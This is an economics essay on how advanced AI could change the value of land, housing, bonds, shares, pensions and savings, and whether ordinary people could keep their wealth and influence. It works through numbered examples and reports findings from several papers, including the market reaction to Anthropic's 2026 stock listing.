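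According to the working-paper version of *No price like home*, railways, steamships and later cars kept land prices down while incomes grew, because they brought distant land within reach of cities and markets. Land prices rose after the Second World War, when transport costs fell less dramatically and governments restricted what people could build. AI could bring more distant land within reach if, for example, driverless cars made long commutes less tiresome. This history suggests that land gains value when demand grows faster than technology and law open up new space, not whenever an economy grows.

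Landowners' share of income has also shrunk over the long run. Land was the most valuable input before the Industrial Revolution. Today all natural resources together receive 5% of income, much less than in the distant past, and there are few signs of recovery. Yet land still makes up about a third of the world's wealth, or almost two-thirds with the buildings on it, according to an estimate cited in EIG's *The surprising economics of the world’s most valuable asset* (2025). That estimate must exclude human capital, the largest item in the World Bank's wealth figures.

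Hirano and Toda (2024), in *Unbalanced Growth and Land Overvaluation*, offer one explanation for why land is expensive despite its modest role in production. They model an economy in which sectors grow at different rates, and find conditions under which people pay more for land than its future rents are worth because they expect to resell it at a higher price. An AI boom could similarly inflate land prices for a while if output from compute grew faster than output from land. An owner who had paid such a price would depend on later buyers to recover it, and the land could lose value even if rents didn't fall.

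Land prices also depend on interest rates. A plot that earns $10,000 a year forever is worth about $333,000 at 3% and $167,000 at 6%. If AI investment doubled interest rates, as in the earlier mortgage example, rents would have to double to keep land prices the same.

### City land depends on wages

The formula treats all land as the same, but a city plot is expensive mostly because of what surrounds it. If a programmer can earn $90,000 in a large city and $60,000 in an equally pleasant small town, they would pay up to $30,000 a year more to live in the city. If homes near the jobs are scarce, landlords can collect most of that, just as Ricardo's landlords collected the extra grain from better soil. At a 5% discount rate, $30,000 a year forever is worth $600,000. If AI cut the city's wage advantage to $10,000, the location would be worth $200,000.

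House prices in expensive cities depend on high pay. Goff, in a newsletter essay about cities and AI, reports that the median American house cost just over 3 times the median income in 1990 and 5.5 times in 2022. The ratio is above 10 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Goff also cites research by Autor showing that the extra pay workers without degrees earn in large cities fell by two-thirds between 1990 and 2015. Graduates have kept a much larger pay advantage, so the price of city land now depends heavily on the office jobs that language models can help with or take over.

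In Beijing, those jobs are concentrated in the center. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) used five language models to rate how far AI could do the tasks in local jobs. After ChatGPT's release, the most exposed neighborhoods gained skilled workers, but wages there stagnated. The increase in workers could by itself explain the stagnation. But if wages continued to stagnate, whatever the cause, people would have less to spend on living near those jobs.

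Expensive land may also speed up automation. Economists Jan Eeckhout, Christoph Hedtrich and Roberto Pinheiro compared American metropolitan areas and found that local housing prices help determine which jobs technology eliminates and where, according to the American Economic Association's *IT investment and the earnings distribution* (2026). A likely reason is that employers in expensive cities must pay clerks enough to cover the rent, while software costs about the same everywhere, so replacing clerks becomes worthwhile there first.

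Bay Area home prices rose about 20% at every level of the market between 2020 and 2022. Since then, luxury homes have done well while prices at the lower end have fallen, according to an analysis by the property company Redfin reported in Fortune (2026). Redfin's chief economist, Daryl Fairweather, attributed the split to some people getting rich from AI while white-collar workers fear for their jobs. Higher mortgage rates could have had a similar effect, since they do much more harm to buyers who borrow than to those who pay cash.

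AI layoffs had "barely caused a ripple" in the American housing market by late 2025, according to Mortgage Professional America's *Why AI could spark a US housing market slowdown*. Employers had blamed AI for just over 48,000 job cuts that year, in a workforce of about 170 million. The evidence so far cannot show how house prices would react to a general fall in wages.

### Ordinary houses, beaches and fields

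A typical house outside the expensive cities may be a poor way to own land. Trammell points out that the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a house's value comes from the building or from nearness to other people, and he expects both to matter less in an automated economy.

Buyers won't pay more for a building than it would cost to build another like it. Suppose a $400,000 house consists of a structure that would cost $300,000 to build and a plot worth $100,000. If robots halved construction costs, buyers would pay at most $150,000 for the structure, and the whole property would be worth $250,000 if the plot's price stayed the same. That would help tenants and first-time buyers, who could get a new house for less. The plot would have to rise to $250,000 to make up the owner's loss.

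Places that people want for their beauty or status should behave differently. Trammell's example is the world's most beautiful beach, which the very rich might bid up without also bidding up single-family homes around Kansas City. Prices in central neighborhoods could rise for the same reason. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that even if wages still bought as many manufactured goods, wealthy owners of capital could outbid workers for homes near the center and leave them with longer commutes. Central land might then keep its price after losing its wage advantage, but wealthy owners of capital would have replaced workers there.

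Farmland has been a good investment even without AGI. American farmland rose from about $1,090 an acre in 2000 to $4,170 in 2024, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily, which is about double after inflation. Prices would not necessarily rise further if consumers became much richer, because people can eat only so much. Large gains would more likely require AI to create demand for the same land for other uses, perhaps solar panels or factories.

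### Sites with a power connection

Developers already want some farmland for data centers, and they can far outbid farmers. Data centers need flat land, water, reliable electricity and good transport, much as farms do. The $8.2 billion campus described earlier might occupy 200 acres, which would cost about $834,000 at average farmland prices. Even at a hundred times that price, the land would cost $83 million, or about 1% of the project, so a developer who has found a suitable site has little reason to haggle.

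But few landowners will receive such an offer. By the earlier estimate, a year of AI investment could buy 73 campuses, which would cover about 15,000 acres. American farms cover roughly 880 million acres. Even a hundredfold expansion would use less than 0.2% of that land, so demand for data-center sites cannot raise the price of an average field much.

Electricity is usually the scarce part of a good site. PJM, which runs the power grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price was about $29 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in mid-2024 and $270 for the following year. Both 2025 auctions reached the price cap, around $330. Data centers, including those in northern Virginia, account for much of the growth in demand. That growth raises the income of power plant owners and the value of land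 that already has a large grid connection, wherever local voters allow construction.

A grid connection is more like the buildings and drains on Ricardo's improved farm than like fertile soil, because utilities can build more power lines and AI companies can put generators on their own sites. That construction takes years, and the owner of a connected site can charge a high price in the meantime. The price would fall once enough new capacity arrived, so a buyer who paid the peak price expecting the shortage to last could be left with a site worth much less than they paid.

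Countries with abundant energy have a similar advantage. Trammell notes that American companies are building data centers in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states because of their oil, with little regard for the size or skill of the local workforce. But natural resources are unlikely to rescue poor countries in general. Even if the poorest countries owned all the world's natural resources, they would collect only about 5% of global income, and foreigners already own much of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

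### Who could wait for the gain

In these examples, the safest people own land outright in places wanted for machines or by rich people, and don't need a wage to keep it. Some farm families are in this position, but a tenant farming the same field would pay more rent. About 40% of American farmers are over 65, and nearly 300 million acres will pass to heirs in the next two decades.

Most homeowners are in a weaker position because they borrowed to buy, which multiplies their gains and losses on a single building in a single place. Suppose the worker from the earlier examples buys the $400,000 house with $80,000 in savings and a $320,000 mortgage. A 20% rise in the price would double the worker's stake to $160,000, and a 20% fall would eliminate it. If robots halve construction costs and the house drops to $250,000, the worker owes $70,000 more than it is worth.

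The worker's job is usually in that place too. At 6% interest over 30 years, the mortgage costs about $23,000 a year. If the wage halves to $30,000, the household has less than $7,000 left for everything else and may have to sell. Neighbors who worked in the same industry could sell at the same time, which would push prices down further. If the land later became very valuable, the gain would go to whoever had the cash to buy it.

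Lenders can delay such sales. WTOP's *If AI replaces white-collar workers* (2026) quotes a housing specialist who says the industry learned in 2008 and 2020 how to help borrowers get through uncertain times or leave a home without foreclosure. Postponing payments works when the borrower expects to earn their old salary again. It would help much less if the borrower's skills had permanently lost their value, because the payments would still come due.

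## Do shares, bonds and pensions protect people whose wages fall?

Savers can spread their money over thousands of companies and sell any of their holdings within days, while a homeowner's money is tied up in one building in one place. Financial assets also give their owners some of the income that would move from workers to capital. Whether that income would make up for lost wages depends on how AI affects prices and interest rates, and on how much people own before their wages fall.

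### Why faster growth would hurt long bonds

A bond is a loan that pays fixed amounts on fixed dates, so existing bonds lose value when interest rates rise and new bonds offer better terms. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the prospect of transformative AI would raise real (after-inflation) interest rates, whether investors expected it to go well or badly. People who expect to be much richer want to spend some of that wealth now, so they borrow more and save less. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save.

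A standard formula in economics captures both cases:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × growth in consumption per person

γ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. With impatience at 1%, γ at 1, no risk of extinction and growth of 1% a year, the real rate is 2%. If people come to expect growth of 4%, the rate rises to 5%. A 3% yearly risk of extinction would also raise it to 5%, even if expected growth stayed at 1%.

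How much value a bond loses depends on how long its owner has to wait for the money. The table shows the price of an inflation-protected bond that makes a single payment, worth $100 in today's money, on its final date.

| Years until payment | Price at a 2% yield | Price at a 5% yield | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $96 | $91 | 6% |
| 10 | $82 | $61 | 25% |
| 30 | $55 | $23 | 58% |

A bondholder who can wait 30 years still receives the full $100 of purchasing power, but a worker who loses a job in year ten and has to sell takes the loss when they most need the money. Short-term savers do better because they can soon lend again at the higher rate.

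Chow and colleagues found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real interest rates, using inflation-protected bonds from four countries and forecasters' surveys covering 89 countries. In an earlier online post, they noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low and concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI within those decades or market prices were badly wrong.

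### How bond markets have reacted to new models

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, used US government bond yields to infer what investors believe about AI. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets at the current price. If a new AI model makes investors expect faster growth, yields should rise. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields typically fell instead around the model releases of 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks.

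In July 2026 the two economists published a larger test, with 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, enough to raise the price of a 30-year single-payment bond by about 3%. They then repeated the analysis with thousands of sets of random dates. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, chance would produce a result as strong about 4% of the time when they counted 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% of the time when they counted 30. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

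The simplest reading is that each release made investors expect consumption to grow more slowly, by 0.049 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points over all 30 releases. That is hard to believe, because the releases impressed forecasters. The other simple reading is that each release made extreme outcomes, such as extinction or limitless abundance, seem less likely, but the numbers this requires are just as large.

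Several economists have proposed reasons why yields could fall even as growth speeds up. Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026) that falling yields need not mean pessimism about growth. Elsewhere they suggest that AI could make government bonds safer by improving the government's finances, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US government default. Yields could also fall if AI makes the rich richer, because the rich save a larger share of their income.

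In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the return on safe assets falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors get for holding shares grows from 6% to over 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that people who hold safe bonds own little of what AI makes valuable and may expect their wages to lose value, so they accept a very low return on their savings. Long bonds would keep their price, but a family living on interest would earn almost nothing.

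A later paper, Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that bond yields fell around the release of models that companies kept to themselves and rose around the release of models that anyone could download. This might mean investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, though the samples are small and other explanations would fit. So far, AI progress has been slightly good for holders of long bonds.

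### Profits that go to someone else's company

Shares could protect people whose wages fall, since they pay out of profits, which would grow if machines replaced paid workers. But Chow and colleagues consider the effect of transformative AI on share prices ambiguous. Suppose a share pays $2 a year, and investors expect that dividend to grow 2% a year and want a 6% return. The share is worth $2 / (0.06 − 0.02), or $50. If AI raises dividend growth to 5% and the return investors want to 8%, the price rises to $67. If they want 9%, it stays at $50, and at 11% it falls to $33. Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting movement in the S&P 500 index of large American companies or the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia around AI model releases.

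The profits may also go to companies that the saver does not own. New firms take business from old ones, and nobody can buy shares in a firm that does not exist yet. Economists call this displacement risk, and Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas modeled it in 2012.

Suppose listed companies earn 100 in profits and workers earn 150. A private AI company then takes some of the listed companies' business and much of the workers' work. Total income grows from 250 to 300, but listed profits fall to 80, wages fall to 90, and the private company collects 130. A worker whose savings are in an index fund of all listed companies loses both wages and savings, even though total income has grown.

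### What protection against AI might cost

In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, applies this idea to AI. In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI's abilities that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it. The household's consumption falls to 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its previous level. The rest of total consumption goes to the founders and early investors who own private AI companies.

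Listed AI shares offer partial protection. They pay 15% of all dividends before a singularity and 32% after it. Their dividends rise to 3.2 times the old level, while those of other shares rise to 1.2 times. The extra money also arrives when the household needs it most, because Chen assumes a fairly cautious household, for which an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much (1/0.75⁴) once consumption has fallen by a quarter. Investors therefore bid up AI shares before a singularity happens.

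| Yearly chance of a singularity | Price of AI shares per dollar of dividends | Price of other shares per dollar of dividends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10.40 | $9.80 |
| 0.5% | $15.50 | $11.10 |
| 1% | $26.50 | $13.30 |

If the chance of a singularity is 1%, AI shares cost twice as much as other shares for the same dividend, so their buyers are in effect paying for insurance. In a year without a singularity, dividends and prices both grow 2%, so AI shares return about 5.8% and other shares about 9.7%. Extinction risk makes the insurance less valuable, since it pays nothing if everyone dies. If a fifth of singularities led to extinction, AI shares would cost $20.50 and others $12.

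Real investors may be paying high prices for AI shares simply because they expect AI companies to earn more, so those prices do not show that investors think this way. The results also depend heavily on how severe the shock is. When output rises tenfold and the household keeps only a twentieth of its former share, its consumption halves and the formula gives no finite price for AI shares. This more likely reflects a limit of the model than unlimited value in the shares.

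Chen wrote the preface and most of an appendix, and AI agents produced almost everything else from a short outline. Chen warns in the preface that one of the paper's three propositions is incorrect as written. It describes a household that would rather block AI than accept a risk it cannot insure against, even if AI would make society as a whole richer. Chen says that the result holds if the model leaves out extinction, and that the AI agents that tested the paper should have caught the mistake. The error does not affect the share prices, and the pricing formula does give $13.30 for other shares under Chen's assumptions.

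### Which AI companies ordinary people can buy

In the model, households cannot buy into private AI companies. That was true of Anthropic until recently. Anthropic (2026) announced on October 26 that it had filed to go public, and trading began on November 19. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and was worth about $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

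Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its initial public offering for individual investors (Revell 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). The offering covered about 5% of the company, so individuals could buy at most about 1% of the company through it. Founders, employees and private investors had already received most of the gain from the rise in the company's value from nothing to $1.5 trillion.

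Investors who got shares in Anthropic's initial public offering paid $83 each. Everyone else had to buy on the open market, where the first trade was at $111.50, 34% higher (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The price soon settled around $97 (Tangermann 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*). At that price, investors in the offering had gained about 17%, and those who bought at the opening had lost about 13%.

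Most workers who come to own Anthropic shares will do so through retirement accounts. *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) reports that experts expect index funds and 401(k) plans to provide that exposure over time. Many index funds weight a company by the shares available to trade, so their stake may start small. These owners would share in any profits but have little say in the company, since its seven founders keep 50.1% of the vote.

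Savers could already buy shares in Alphabet, which owns Google, and in Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. SpaceX, now a large investor in AI, went public in June. OpenAI had not listed its shares when Anthropic did, so the public could invest in OpenAI only through companies that own part of it, such as Microsoft. Buying shares in the listed companies protects savers if the gains from AI go to those companies, but not if they go to a new startup.

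### When the data centers are the stranded asset

AI companies could also lose money themselves. *Anthropic files for its IPO* (Primack, 2026) reports that the AI giants' revenue is massive but not keeping pace with their spending. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives the company's revenue for the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, puts its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. That is about 25 years of revenue at the first-half rate. But revenue was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, and a company that keeps growing quickly could meet these commitments comfortably. If growth stalls, Anthropic would have committed to buy far more compute than it can sell.

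Data centers can easily become stranded assets, for some of the same reasons as power stations. The $8.2 billion campus described earlier costs about $59,000 for each of its 140,000 chips. If a chip lasts five years and investors want 8% a year, it has to earn about $1.80 an hour, including 11 cents for electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. If overbuilding pushes the rental price down to $1, the owner recovers only about 53% of the investment but keeps the chip running, because the rent is still far more than the cost of electricity.

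A crash in AI shares would not necessarily help workers. If it came with a glut of compute, the glut would lower the ceiling on wages for jobs that machines can do. A paralegal with a retirement account full of technology shares could lose savings while the software competing for the paralegal's job got cheaper. Railway investors in Britain in the 1840s and fiber-optic investors around 2000 also lost heavily on networks that carried traffic for decades afterward.

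Competition could have a similar effect without any overbuilding. If several companies sell equally good models, customers can push prices down toward the cost of running the models, and the gains go to the buyers of AI. As Mowshowitz reads its filing, Anthropic's plan depends on AI that improves AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't achieve this. A fund that holds every listed AI company is less exposed to one company's failure, but it would still lose value if they all had to cut prices.

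### Pensions that depend on wages and pensions that do not

A funded pension plan invests contributions and pays retirees from the proceeds. Many state pensions instead pay today's retirees out of taxes on today's wages, in which case

pension = tax rate × average wage × workers per pensioner

A 16% tax on a $60,000 wage, with 2.5 workers for each pensioner, funds a pension of $24,000. If wages halve, the government has to cut the pension to $12,000, double the tax to 32% of a smaller wage, or find the money elsewhere. Pension rules can also pass on the fall in wages automatically. American Social Security adjusts a worker's past earnings for changes in the average wage when it calculates a new pension, so a general fall in wages would shrink the pensions of people about to retire.

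Funded pensions do not depend on other people's wages in the same way. In a defined-benefit plan, the employer promises a fixed pension, and the fund can buy long-term bonds whose payments match what it owes. If interest rates rise, those bonds lose value, but their payments stay the same, so the fund can still pay the pensions. Workers still depend on the employer to fill any gap in the fund, which an employer that AI has put out of business cannot do.

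Contributions to a defined-contribution account stop when the worker's wages stop. Someone who contributes $6,000 a year for 35 years at a 4% return after inflation retires with about $442,000. If the job disappears after ten years, the account reaches about $192,000 by the same retirement date, provided the worker withdraws nothing early. At 8%, the figures are about $1.03 million and $595,000. Higher returns reduce the share of the final balance lost, because early contributions have longer to grow than later ones.

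### How much capital replaces a wage

A worker who wanted to live on investments alone, without touching the capital, would need $60,000 divided by the yearly return.

| | 4% return | 8% return |
|---|---|---|
| Capital that pays $60,000 a year forever | $1.5 million | $750,000 |
| Capital that pays $60,000 a year for 35 years and then runs out | $1.12 million | $699,000 |
| Years of saving $15,000 a year to reach the sum in the first row | 41 | 21 |

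Even at an 8% return, a worker who saved a quarter of their pay would need two decades to reach the goal. With ten years' warning, the same worker would have about $180,000 at 4%, which would bring in roughly $7,200 a year, or $217,000 at 8%, which would bring in roughly $17,400. The average household in the bottom half of American households owns $125,000, which would bring in $5,000 to $10,000 a year at those rates, even if the household owed nothing and could invest all of it.

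If an AI boom raised returns from 4% to 8%, someone with $750,000 in bonds that pay 4% forever would still receive $30,000 a year. Only new savings, cash and claims on growing profits would benefit from the higher return.

If many people saw this coming, they might all try to save at once. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca assumes that when transformative AI arrives, households get control of AI workers in proportion to the wealth they hold. This gives people a reason to build up wealth beforehand, even if their capital earns little in the meantime. In the model, interest rates on one-year loans rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this incentive. Maresca's later model instead produces rates near zero. The two models differ in who gains from AI and how, which is a good reason not to rely on any single forecast of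 returns.

Workers' savings also matter to the companies that borrow them. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when the owners of machines and AI could fund automation without those savings, a point they call breakaway. Suppose an economy must invest 20 a year to keep automating, and owners save 40% of their income while workers save 10%. If owners earn 40 and workers earn 60, the owners save 16 and need 4 more from the workers. Once owners earn 50, they save 20 and can fund all the investment themselves.

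Breakaway can happen even if automation reduces output. If total income fell to 95 but the owners' part rose to 55, the owners would save 22. Edhan and Hellman also find that investors would start to rely less on workers' savings while those savings were still useful, because the investors could see wages shrinking. Workers could still buy shares, but these findings weaken the hope that companies must keep paying people so that somebody can fund their investment.

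### Who would buy the output?

A more familiar hope is that companies must keep paying people so that somebody can buy their products. Imas examines this argument in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, starting with an imaginary island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more. When machines take over the fishing and harvesting, the workers lose their income. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines sit idle.

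Imas then builds a model in which people spend a basic amount whatever they earn, plus part of each dollar of income. At first, workers receive 60% of income and spend 90 cents of each dollar, while owners spend 20 cents. On average, people spend 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 of each dollar. With basic spending of 38, output is 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100. AI then cuts workers' share to 5%, so average spending falls to about 0.24 of each dollar. Lower prices raise basic spending to only 40, and output falls to about 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

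The weak point is whether companies would invest the owners' savings. Normally, when people save more, interest rates fall until companies borrow the money and spend it on new equipment. Imas calculates that investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50% to fill the gap, which he considers unrealistic without many more profitable projects. If interest rates could not fall far enough, output would shrink to about 37.

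Imas nevertheless thinks AI will probably not shrink the economy. The change would take time, people keep finding new things to want, and governments would probably respond. Owners could also spend without limit on the contests Trammell describes, such as lawsuits and armies. AI companies are now borrowing so much that Krugman worries about high interest rates, whereas a savings glut would lower them. Slower growth seems more likely than a collapse.

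Even if the economy as a whole needs well-paid customers, no single company has to employ them. A firm that replaces a $60,000 employee with a $5,000 machine saves $55,000 and loses only what that employee spent on its products, which may be a few hundred dollars. Each firm can therefore gain by automating, even if all firms would sell more if none did.

The shortfall could also build up slowly as people save less. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people save part of their wages for retirement, and those savings pay for the country's equipment. As old software accumulates, companies need fewer programmers, wages fall, and the young save less. In one simulation, national income first rises 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting level, while the stock of equipment shrinks by 65% and wages fall by a quarter. With a much higher saving rate, the same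 technology leaves people permanently better off.

A shortage of customers would hurt shares in supermarkets, banks and other companies that sell to wage earners, so a broad index fund would still depend partly on wages. Long government bonds would do better if governments kept paying, because weak spending pushes interest rates down. The 30-year bond that loses 58% when its yield rises from 2% to 5% would gain 81% if the yield fell from 2% to zero.

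## Can people keep their savings and still lose influence?

A family could own a house and shares that gain value for decades and still end up with little say over the economy around it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls this relative disempowerment, in which people remain well off in absolute terms while their share of wealth and of economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy produces more than ever. Both could result from a slow loss of human influence as machines replace people in the economy, the state and culture, without any sudden seizure of power.

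### How markets could stop following people

Companies make what ordinary people want because ordinary people have money to spend, and most of them get that money by working. Consumer spending equals about 70% of American GDP, and pay for labor equals about 60%.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to break this circle. Suppose two freight companies use equally good AI, but one has managers review every decision about prices and suppliers. Its rival responds faster and charges less, so the cautious company must drop the reviews or lose customers. Companies can also copy a capable AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but face few equivalent costs for AI. Once workers and employers expect machines to take over a job, they stop paying for training in it, which leaves people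 less able to compete.

As wages shrink, households buy a smaller share of what companies sell. Firms then design products for whoever is spending, such as the owners of machines or companies buying equipment for their AI operations. A boycott that would once have ruined a company might cost it only 5% of its sales. People may also let AI systems choose their products and investments, so their remaining spending would reflect their own wishes less closely. At the extreme, most economic activity could consist of building computing infrastructure for purposes unrelated to anything people want. GDP could still grow quickly, which would make this loss of influence easy to miss.

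People whose wealth grows more slowly than others' can end up able to buy less than before when the things they need are in limited supply. Suppose a retired couple lives on $40,000 a year of dividends and spends $25,000 of it on housing, food and energy. AI doubles their dividends to $80,000 and makes almost everything else they buy nearly free. If richer buyers bid up land and power until the couple's housing, food and energy cost four times as much, the couple needs $100,000 a year for them and falls $20,000 short. Kulveit and colleagues add that suppliers might stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on, because serving AI companies pays better. Machines could use deserts for a long time before they competed for farmland, so prices would probably rise first for electricity and well-located land.

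### The arithmetic of a shrinking share

Suppose ordinary people own 90% of all wealth, and their wealth grows 5% a year while everyone else's grows 10%.

| Years | Ordinary people's wealth, compared with the start | Their share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 90% |
| 25 | 3.4 times | 74% |
| 50 | 11.5 times | 47% |
| 75 | 39 times | 22% |
| 100 | 132 times | 8% |

At the start, ordinary people own nine dollars for every dollar the others own. Their wealth grows 5% a year and the others' grows 10%, so this ratio halves about every 15 years. The result depends mostly on the gap between the growth rates. If the others' wealth grew 6% a year, ordinary people would still own 85% of the total after 50 years.

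A starting share of 90% is also generous. The richest tenth of adults own 75% of the world's personal wealth. If the other nine-tenths started with the remaining 25%, the growth rates in the table would leave them with about 3% after 50 years.

Ordinary people could fall behind even if they invest as well as everyone else. If everyone earns 10% but ordinary people spend half of their return, their wealth grows only 5%. People without a wage have to spend more of their return than people with one. The worker in the earlier example could replace a $60,000 wage with $750,000 invested at 8%, but would spend the entire return every year. Those savings would stay at $750,000, while the wealth of investors who spent nothing would double every nine years.

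Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, does not regard extreme wealth inequality as a problem in itself. Someone with a very high income and no fear of illness has little reason to mind that somebody else owns a galaxy. But he accepts that people have good reason to fear extreme wealth when its owners can turn it into political power. Political influence depends heavily on relative wealth, so a $1,000 donation matters less to a candidate once other donors give ten times as much as before.

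### Would today's rich stay on top?

Rudolf Laine expects capital to matter more than ever after AGI. He argues that rich investors today struggle to turn money into results because exceptional people are hard to recognize, impossible to copy and often motivated by something other than pay, so a small company with talented founders has a chance against a wealthy one. Once the best workers are AI systems, anyone with enough money can run thousands of copies of them, and founders without money lose their advantage. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (Tabarrok, 2025) is an attempt to rebut Laine's claims.

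Laine worries that AGI would freeze social ranks. A person born without capital could no longer rise through work, and the leading families would be those that were rich when AGI arrived. Laine does not predict that most people would be poor, since governments could pay everyone a comfortable income.

So far, newcomers have still been able to rise in the AI industry. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google had more money, data and computers than any startup. OpenAI still released ChatGPT first, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, was worth about $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026, according to AP. But both companies rose by attracting scarce human talent, so their success doesn't show whether newcomers could still rise once machines supplied the talent.

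Trammell and Patel reach a similar conclusion from growth theory. Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think scarce labor prevented this in the past. They compare the rich to people who own all the oases in a desert. Suppose the owners sell 100 barrels of water a day at $10 each and earn $1,000. If they dig enough wells to sell 1,000 barrels, people have all the water they need and pay only 50 cents a barrel. The owners then earn $500, and everyone else has cheap water. In the same way, extra machines used to earn less and less because there were too few workers to run them, while the workers' pay rose.

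Robots that need no workers would remove this limit, because the thousandth robot would be nearly as useful as the hundredth. Most wealth would eventually belong to those who started out richest, saved the most and required their heirs to do the same. Investors would also need to take enough risk to keep up without going bankrupt.

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth. Trammell and Patel expect income to become even more unequal than that, because the coefficient for share ownership appears to be well over 0.9. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

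If full automation left labor earning little, it would also end two ways of catching up. Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive, and young people have built up wealth by saving from their wages.

Trammell and Patel's main proposal is a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They would tax large inheritances especially, because people seem to care less about what their heirs receive than about their own future spending. Around half of what people leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so an inheritance tax should discourage saving less than other taxes on wealth. Governments could also help small savers pool their money, and require the very rich to spend a minimum amount each year to slow the growth of their fortunes.

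The difficulty is that capital can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. At a 5% return, the lower-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about eight years. At a 100% return, this would take less than a year.

### Could owners of capital be outgrown too?

Beren Millidge doubts that even the owners of capital would keep their position. He thinks a new economy creates new kinds of capital, which owners of the old kind are slow to recognize. Buying an index fund would not solve this, because much of the growth goes to new companies the fund does not yet hold. Investors also know less about a company than the people or AI systems that run it, so they cannot negotiate for all the value it creates. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, Kulveit cites Millidge's argument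 and predicts that the human share of capital will fall to roughly zero.

Millidge argues that even a leak of 1% would eventually dilute the original owners. This is mathematically true, but the speed depends on the size of the leak. If newcomers received 1% of the new wealth each time total wealth doubled, and existing owners shared the rest in proportion to their holdings, the original owners' share would take about 138 doublings to halve. If newcomers received half of the new wealth, the original owners would keep only 24% of their starting share after five doublings, although their fortunes would be 7.6 times as large. Millidge thinks existing owners have usually captured less than half of new wealth, and expects people to become richer in absolute terms as they lose economic power.

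Existing owners may do better than this suggests. Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth that railroads made possible went to people who bought and sold the goods carried by rail, not to the railroads' owners. If AI is similar, a supermarket or a hospital could gain more from it than the company that built it, and an investor who owned a little of everything would share in that gain.

Large fortunes also tend to disperse, as Mankiw argues against Piketty in *Yes, r > g. So What?* (2015), where r is the return on wealth and g is the growth rate of the economy. He estimates that heirs spend about 3% of a fortune a year, that dividing it among a growing number of descendants reduces each share by about 2%, and that taxes take another 2%. Wealth per heir therefore grows faster than the economy only if r exceeds g by more than about seven percentage points.

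If automation raised the return on wealth to 30% a year, a family that lost 7% to spending, division and tax would still grow 23% richer each year. Wages would grow far more slowly, even at the 10% a year in the optimistic version of Restrepo's model. Among the rich, wealth would concentrate in fortunes that avoided these losses, such as those held in trusts that forbid heirs to spend the principal. American foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets each year, but at such returns their assets would still grow about 25% a year.

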